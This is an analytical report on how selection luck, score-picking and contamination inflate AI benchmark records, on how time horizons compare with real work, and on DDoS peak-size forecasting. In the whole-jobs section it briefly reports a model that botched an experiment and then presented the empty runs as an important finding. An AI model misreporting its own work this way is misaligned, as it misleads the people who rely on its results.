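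Luck also inflates the top score in realistic contests, though by less. Suppose 1,000 independent classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each is tested on 3,000 items. The best score is 91.7% on average. One classifier's score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/3,000), or 0.55 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. This puts the best score about 1.8 points above the true accuracy, close to the exact figure of 1.7.

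The inflated score can also hide real progress. A new model with a true accuracy of 91.1% is better than all the others by a margin that researchers would normally call statistically significant, but it has only a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%.

### When the bias shrinks

The table gives the average excess of the best score over the best true accuracy in Møllersen and Holsbø's calculations and simulations.

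| Case | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 equal, independent classifiers, 3,000 items, true accuracy 90% | 1.73 |
| 100 classifiers | 1.35 |
| 5,000 classifiers | 1.96 |
| 1,000 items | 2.94 |
| 10,000 items | 0.96 |
| True accuracies spread over 2.5 points | 1.29 |
| Correlated classifiers | 1.40 |
| Spread and correlated | 1.01 |

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes a test four times as long. The number of entrants matters less, since a fiftyfold increase in classifiers adds only 0.6 points. When true accuracies differ, there are fewer real contenders because the weaker entrants have little chance of coming first.

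Luck inflates the top score less when the classifiers' results are correlated. Classifiers that get the same items right share their good luck, so less of the winner's luck is its own. Møllersen and Holsbø based their correlation on how often leading image classifiers agree. But shared luck also makes the top score less predictable, roughly doubling its standard deviation.

These effects are large on real leaderboards. SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on 500 real software problems. If its 173 entrants had been equally good and independent, luck would have inflated the top score by nearly five points. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the actual inflation at 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

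To estimate the bias, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the systems on that draw. They measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test, and averaged this gap over 5,000 draws. Then they scaled the average down, because scores on the full test are less noisy than scores on a smaller draw. The method doesn't assume that systems succeed or fail independently on a task.

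Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50, and it exceeded one point on seven. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Correcting for the bias reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Luck is unlikely to decide which model ranks first when the lead is big enough. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a materials-science benchmark, GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the random draws.

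### Three public competitions

Møllersen and Holsbø also analysed three competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model. In one, 3,558 teams predicted obesity risk for 13,840 test cases, and the winner scored 91.16%. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best system's true accuracy was 90.50%. The correction is small, but about a quarter of the teams scored above 90.50%, so the final order near the top is weak evidence of which system was best.

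In a contest to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%. The test had about 15,000 images, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

In the third competition, teams built systems to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Each system's score was the chance that it would rank a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion. The winner scored 0.949, which Møllersen and Holsbø reduce to 0.899. The correction is so large partly because only about 130 of the 7,687 test images would have shown a melanoma, which made the score much noisier than the size of the test suggests.

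The corrected figure is probably too low. Almost two thirds of the systems scored above 0.899. If no system were truly better than that, luck should have put at most about half of the systems above it, unless the test happened to be easy for all of them. Møllersen and Holsbø themselves say that treating the systems as independent exaggerates the bias in this case.

### Choosing which score to publish

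A developer can also increase the luck in its top score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was possible on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, where developers could withdraw variants without publishing their scores. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google.

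How much this helped is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice. In one passage they put the gain at about 100 rating points for ten variants, and in another at about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

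The two simulations measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator, distinguishes finding a truly better variant from picking a lucky one. The operator considers finding a better variant a proper use of a benchmark, while any score gain from luck fades as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the error bars overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps only the higher score benefits from that noise. The error bars were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the top score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average. A model with a 22-point lead would win only 53% of votes, but that lead could move it up several places.

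The operator's defence also depends on the public getting the version that won. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

The rules have since become stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Those later votes play no part in choosing which variant to release, so they are not biased by that choice. A developer who wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

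However, developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena's undated post *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. The public list can therefore leave out many of the attempts behind a top score.

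### Old rankings on new questions

Testing models on new data can show how much of a lead was real. The best-known case comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test of 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

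Luck in selecting the top model can't explain a fall that large. The original test was so long that picking the best of even 1,000 equally good, independent classifiers would have inflated the top score by only about half a point. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. The newest models would have lost the most if the cause had been years of tuning to the same test, which could have inflated scores more than luck did. The models' order hardly changed, with the top model moving to third.

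Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the fall to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. Correcting for that bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained.

Language models are harder to test this way because their training data may contain the test questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on original and reworded questions. No model moved more than three places, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. If all models have memorised about the same amount, their scores rise by similar amounts and their order barely changes.

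That assumption may no longer be safe. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four newer base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base led with an average of 85.2 on 20 benchmarks, but could write out many of the test questions and answers unprompted. Counting those questions as wrong reduced its average to 68.6 and put it last. This adjustment is harsh, because the model could presumably have answered some of them anyway. But on HumanEval, a programming test, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their solutions.

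Correcting a score for luck does not correct it for leaked questions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a different test because SWE-bench Verified was "increasingly contaminated". The corrected 78.3% may therefore still be too high.

### What the bias does to a trend

If luck adds two points to the top score every year, the trend line is two points too high but has the right slope. The slope is wrong only if this bias changes. In Møllersen and Holsbø's figures, going from 100 to 5,000 equally good entrants would look like 0.6 points of progress, and replacing a test of 3,000 items with one of 1,000 would look like 1.2 points. As accuracy nears 100%, the bias shrinks and the trend understates progress. The bias is 2.07 points when true accuracy is 85% and 1.24 when it is 95%, so a real gain of ten points appears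 as 9.2.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues note that seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point bias. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only when their lead exceeds the bias. This rule is cautious because the old record was probably too high as well, so some of the bias cancels when the two scores are compared. A small rise is still weak evidence of progress.

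Luck on this scale can determine which model holds a record, but it can't explain gains as large as those on FrontierMath in 2026. Luck matters more for measures with wide error bars, such as time horizons.

### Correcting a top score

The most direct remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. New questions remove the luck of the first test, and if developers have never seen them, they also expose memorisation. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes a new set of school mathematics problems, modelled on a popular benchmark, on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. It proposes sealed exams, whose questions stay secret until the test. The highest score on a sealed exam will still tend to be too high, because secrecy doesn't remove the luck involved in picking the top scorer.

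Averaging repeated runs evens out differences between a model's attempts at the same task, but it doesn't correct for a test that happens to contain tasks the model is good at. Xu and colleagues' correction allows for the choice of tasks but takes each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between attempts.

Ordinary error bars show how noisy a score is, but they don't correct for the inflation that comes from picking the highest score. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the range of ranks each system could plausibly hold. Both leaders on SWE-bench Verified could rank anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 systems belong to a top group that the test can't reliably separate.

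Shrinkage adjusts scores by moving each one towards the group average. In its simplest form, it reduces each score's distance from the average by a fixed share, which is the variance due to noise divided by the variance of all the scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The share is 2.25/9, or a quarter, so a score eight points above average moves to six points above.

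Møllersen and Holsbø tested the James–Stein estimator, a standard method of shrinking scores towards their average, on simulated contests in which the best true accuracy was 90%. It estimated that accuracy at 90.0% when all the classifiers were equally accurate, but at 88.8% when they differed. Their own version shrinks scores towards a target chosen so that the shrunken scores would reproduce the observed maximum. It corrected too little, giving 91.3% when the classifiers were equal and 90.8% when they differed.

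Shrinkage works worst when one system really is far ahead. The standard version cuts the cassava contest winner's score from 91.3% to 82.1%, although the winner's lead was unlikely to be due to luck. Testing such a system on new images would be a better check than shrinking its score.

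## Whether benchmark records reflect performance in ordinary work

Even when corrected for luck, a top score measures performance on a test, and most jobs differ from tests. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, whereas an employee often has to work out what the client wants and whether the result is any good.

People who doubt that benchmarks reflect ordinary work claim that models are worse at real work than their scores suggest, and also that they are improving more slowly at real work than on tests. The first claim can be true without the second. A benchmark that always overstated ability thirtyfold would be a poor guide to what a company can delegate today, but it would still give the right growth rate.

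### How METR measures a time horizon

METR reports test results as a time horizon, measured in hours of human work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

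An AI agent then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

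The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which METR needed because it considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on the old set. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide because the old set had few very long tasks, the human times for many of those were guesses, and the best models were close to solving everything in the set.

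She also doubts that the idea works for much longer tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month of programming usually splits into smaller jobs. If agents can do each of those jobs and keep good records, they may complete projects far longer than their measured horizon.

### Why the doubling time is firmer than the horizon

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) tested the trend without that assumption. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But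 the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope.

One such error, which ErnestScribbler raises and outsiders can't check, is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would finish sooner than a typical professional, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 in 16 months, a doubling every four months. If the 16-hour tasks would take a typical professional 32 hours, the horizon actually doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months, and the measured trend would understate how fast it grew.

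A tenfold increase in task length may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise.

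### Success half the time or four times in five

Few employers would delegate work to a system that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. A forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply that β is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 30 seconds.

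METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Even the 80% horizon is partly determined by the 50% one. METR (2026) notes that its fitted curve has only two parameters, so the curve can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

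METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. This is weaker support for the trend than it sounds, because the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon whenever β stays the same.

A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

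### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than METR's tasks but has no natural unit. It relies on a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which builds two similar indices, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit the known results. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models were tested on both.

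Epoch AI rates models on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without this ability rose by six points a year.

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

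More frequent releases could have produced some of this, because each new model is another chance at a record. Epoch AI repeated the analysis using only the main numbered models of three large developers, and again with values filled in between records so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The broad result held, so extra attempts are an unlikely explanation.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five tries and no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up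 as much in other kinds of work.

### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark horizons with data on what AI agents do for researchers at OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its ECI score. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times those figures.

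A second comparison uses Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. If the first comparison used the same internal figures, its benchmark estimates were between six and seven hours.

OpenAI explained its method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and published a follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November. An AI classifier reviews the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the time a person would probably have needed and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

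These tasks differ from METR's in ways that bias the comparison in both directions. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. The professionals whose times METR recorded had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. This makes METR's horizons look long compared with figures based on employees' times. But OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and presumably keep some of the work they expect an agent to get wrong, which makes the internal success rates look better.

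Naam takes his Google figure from the company's publication on its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also finds that AI has not significantly sped up the company's AI research from end to end. It adds that some parts of the process are becoming automated, with people still involved.

A gap of this size is consistent with METR's own warnings. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and a factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. In an early check, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues. Its submissions passed the project's automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 that reviewers examined was good enough to accept unchanged. Naam's ratios are therefore stronger evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of work in general than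 against METR's measurements.

They also don't show that the agents are of little use. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with a 12-minute horizon if people direct the agent, check its work and accept that many attempts will fail.

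### Three objections to the comparison

Naam responds to critics who say that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index probably matters least. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and a software score of 164. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year while METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points, so using the software score would shorten the estimated horizon by less than a third. By comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the two ends differ by a factor of about three in horizon.

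METR's direct measurements give a similar estimate. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have an 80% horizon of about five hours, compared with the six or seven hours implied by Naam's ratios.

Anthropic seems to be ahead on some real work, and it has published less about its agents' success on internal tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Public tests suggest a modest lead. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, Anthropic's best model succeeds about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a curve like GPT-5's, that would correspond to a horizon about three times as long, far short of 33 times.

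Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. Real requests can be impossible because they rest on a mistaken idea, lack a necessary file or ask for an experiment that can't work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table applies this adjustment to GPT-5's curve.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
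|---|---|---|
| None | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 104 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 88 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 19% | 76 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 20% | 73 minutes | None |

If 19% of requests fail regardless of length, the 80% horizon shrinks about fortyfold, as much as in Naam's comparisons, even though the agent is no less capable. If 20% fail, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. The 50% horizon falls by less than half in either case, so it is much better for comparing a benchmark with real requests.

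OpenAI's November data allow a rough comparison of 50% time horizons. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That puts their 50% horizon near the bottom of that range, around a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The models and standards of success differ, so the true ratio could be several times larger or smaller. But even if 19% of the tasks were impossible, that would account for less than a factor of two, leaving most of the gap.

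The results also varied a lot by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference systems, which run finished models. A single horizon for "real work" hides this variation, as a single benchmark does.

### Whole jobs

Tests built from complete pieces of paid work don't require converting anything into hours. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the work a professional delivered. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

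The best agent still fails on most of these projects, although it succeeds on about 16 times as many as the best agent of a year earlier. A client who used either of the other two models would see half the best agent's success rate.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the first round of results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about the models.

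The second round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same ECI score. Epoch AI could not have predicted from those ECI scores which model would be more useful in its office.

The scores behind "none on any task" are better than the phrase suggests, because a task counts as done only if the work meets the whole standard. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would do so 54% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how steady improvement can produce years of failure and then a quick run of successes.

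Hong and colleagues also removed a task from the test because a model could do it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, its pass rate can stay at zero no matter how much of the office's work they take over. The test is good evidence about the remaining tasks but weaker evidence about the share of work that AI can do.

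METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI's economic effects to take decades, said he was not surprised. Epoch AI similarly found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

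This evidence all concerns how capable models are, not how fast they are improving, and it is fairly consistent. Benchmark records overstate what models can do unaided in ordinary work, perhaps by a factor of ten or more in task length. They overstate it most on tasks where a good result is hard to define.

### Whether ordinary work is improving more slowly

Evidence on growth has to come from the same measure at two or more dates, which rules out most of the results above. The score on METR's design task, for example, is zero now and would have been zero a year ago, even if the designs have become much better since. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

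METR's time horizon has the longest record, and its growth has sped up. The table's earlier figures come from ryan_greenblatt's August 2025 forum post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt | Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
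| Kinniment and colleagues | Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Naam says real work has not kept up. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is the most direct evidence for slower growth, but it covers only four months at one company, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to small changes in the share of impossible requests.

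Giving agents harder work could also hide some of the improvement. OpenAI says its researchers now give agents more complex work. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on easy one-hour tasks and from 30% to 50% on hard one-hour tasks. If hard tasks meanwhile go from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate falls from 70% to 66%. OpenAI nevertheless found that success rates generally rose between January and July, so the agents improved enough to outweigh any such shift.

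Success on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which multiplies the odds of success by about 27. On METR's curve, the odds of success at a given task length are proportional to the horizon raised to the power β. If β is 1, the horizon on these projects also grew 27-fold, doubling every 2.7 months. The same calculation gives 3.9 months for the two models at 21%. The estimate is crude, because the projects vary in length and the starting rate is based on only six successes. But it does not suggest that performance on paid work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks, even though success rates on paid work are still far lower.

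Epoch AI's two rounds are harder to interpret. Anthropic's leading model met 65% of the requirements in the first round and 82% a few weeks later, while OpenAI's met 65% both times. Unless the tasks or the marking changed, Anthropic's new version brought a large gain and OpenAI's brought none on average.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam finds the same scenario more than a hundred times too high. They can both be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the pace of progress and Naam the length of task that agents complete reliably. But METR's estimate of the faster pace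 is based partly on ECI points, so it can't show whether ordinary work has sped up too.

Estimating performance at work more accurately from benchmark results would still leave it uncertain how fast models will improve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's results and finds that they match the data almost equally well but give very different forecasts.

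## Peak attack sizes and factoring records as planning figures

Network engineers and cryptographers must choose defences years before the attacks come. Both have used past records to decide how strong those defences should be, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Capacity for the largest attack

A denial-of-service attack succeeds if its traffic exceeds the target's capacity, even briefly. Suppose a network that can absorb 10 gigabits per second suffers 99 attacks of one gigabit per second and one of 40. The average attack is 1.4 gigabits per second, but the largest still takes the network offline. Cloudflare has seen record-breaking attacks end after 35 seconds and warns that recovery from even a short attack can take hours or days. Nobody can add capacity in 35 seconds, so a network needs enough of it before the attack starts.

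Few websites could afford enough capacity to absorb the largest attacks, so many rely on a provider that protects thousands of sites. Customers can share the same spare capacity because such attacks rarely hit many of them at once. The provider still needs more capacity than any one customer would, because the largest attack across 10,000 customers will usually exceed the largest attack on a given customer.

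The provider must then decide how much capacity to buy. It could fit the tail of the distribution of attack sizes and plan for a return level, such as the size that one attack in ten million exceeds. Google instead based its planning on record attack sizes.

### Google's extrapolation

Menscher (2020), in *Exponential growth in DDoS attack volumes*, explained that Google groups attacks by what they exhaust, because attackers have dozens of techniques. Attacks that fill network links are measured in bits per second, those that overload the equipment that forwards traffic in packets per second, and those that overload web servers in requests per second. An attack can be large on one measure and modest on another. For example, a terabit per second is 100 million packets per second if each packet holds 1,250 bytes, but 1.25 billion if each holds 100.

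Google analysed hundreds of significant attacks on its own systems, along with credible reports from other companies. It plotted the largest attacks of the past decade on three measures, all of which had grown exponentially, and extended the trends to estimate how much spare capacity it would need.

The internet had also grown exponentially, which gave defenders more bandwidth and computing power. After allowing for this, Menscher found the trends "less concerning, though still problematic". For example, if the largest attack grew by a hypothetical 30% a year and a network's capacity by 25%, the ratio of attack size to capacity would double in about 18 years.

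In September 2017, attackers sent requests with forged return addresses to 180,000 servers, which sent their much larger replies to Google. The traffic reached 2.5 terabits per second, four times the record of 623 gigabits from a year earlier. Three years later, it was still the largest attack reported, and Menscher wrote that it reduced confidence in the forecast for bits per second.

A rough forecast of the record attack size depends heavily on whether it includes that attack. Salvador's *Bigger and badder*, which extends Google's data with Cloudflare's, gives a peak of 309 gigabits per second for 2013. From then to the 2016 record, the peak grew 26% a year, which would lead to about 5 terabits per second in 2025. From 2013 to the 2017 record, it grew 69% a year, which would lead to 164 terabits per second. The record at the end of 2025 was 31.4 terabits per second, according to Cloudflare's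 *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, or about six times the first forecast and a fifth of the second.

In March 2014, malicious code inserted into thousands of websites made visitors' browsers flood YouTube with 2.7 million requests per second. The next record Google knew of was 6 million, in 2020. Peak requests per second had grown so much more slowly than the other measures that Menscher suspected Google was underestimating future attacks.

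Google reported an attack of 46 million requests per second in 2022 and one of 398 million in 2023, the latter 66 times the figure from three years earlier. The 2023 attack used a new technique called Rapid Reset, in which a machine cancels each request immediately after opening it so that it can send the next without waiting for an answer. The two earlier records, set within six years, contained no information about this technique because attackers had not yet used it.

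The table projects each measure forward at its pre-2020 growth rate. This method is simpler than Google's because it uses only two data points per measure. The 2025 packet figure comes from *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco).

| Measure, per second | Early record | Largest in Google's data, 2020 | Forecast for 2025 | Record by late 2025 | Record divided by forecast |
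|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 309 billion (2013) | 2.5 trillion | 11 trillion | 31.4 trillion | 2.8 |
| Packets | 230 million (2015) | 690 million | 2.1 billion | 14.1 billion | 6.8 |
| Requests | 2.7 million (2014) | 6 million | 12 million | 398 million (2023) | 34 |

All three forecasts are too low, and the one for requests, which Menscher trusted least, is by far the worst. The packet forecast also depends on which attack is used as the starting point. Starting from an attack of 445 million packets per second that Google recorded in 2015 would halve the forecast. That attack was so large that Google's engineers initially suspected a monitoring fault.

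The records for bits and packets rose mainly in a short burst. The record for bits grew by about 30% a year between 2013 and October 2024, when Cloudflare measured an attack of 5.6 terabits per second. At that rate it would have reached 31.4 terabits per second in 2031, but it reached that level about a year after the October 2024 attack. Part of the reason was a botnet called Aisuru, which Yoachimik and Pacheco estimate had infected between one and four million machines. Cloudflare has not announced a larger attack in either of its reports on 2026, and the 2023 record for requests also appears to stand.

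Besides making a forecast, Google built more capacity than the trends called for, designed its systems to slow down under overload instead of failing completely, and wrote instructions for engineers to follow if the systems did fail. An engineer who expects the forecast to be wrong by a factor of several needs such precautions, because buying 34 times the forecast capacity is seldom feasible.

Engineers can also use a record as a sign that something has changed, although not as a forecast of what will happen next. Salvador writes that unusually high request rates prompted Cloudflare to look for a cause. In one case, it found that attackers had moved from hijacked household devices to rented cloud computers, which are far more powerful.

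### Ordinary attacks

Cloudflare's data on ordinary attacks are useful for other decisions, such as whether to automate the response. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare blocked about 8,200 network-layer attacks an hour, and 96% ended within ten minutes. That is too little time for a human analyst to respond, so the response would have to be automatic even if no attack ever exceeded a gigabit per second. Some attacks last much longer. One in August, from a Mirai-type botnet of hijacked household devices, continued for 49.7 hours.

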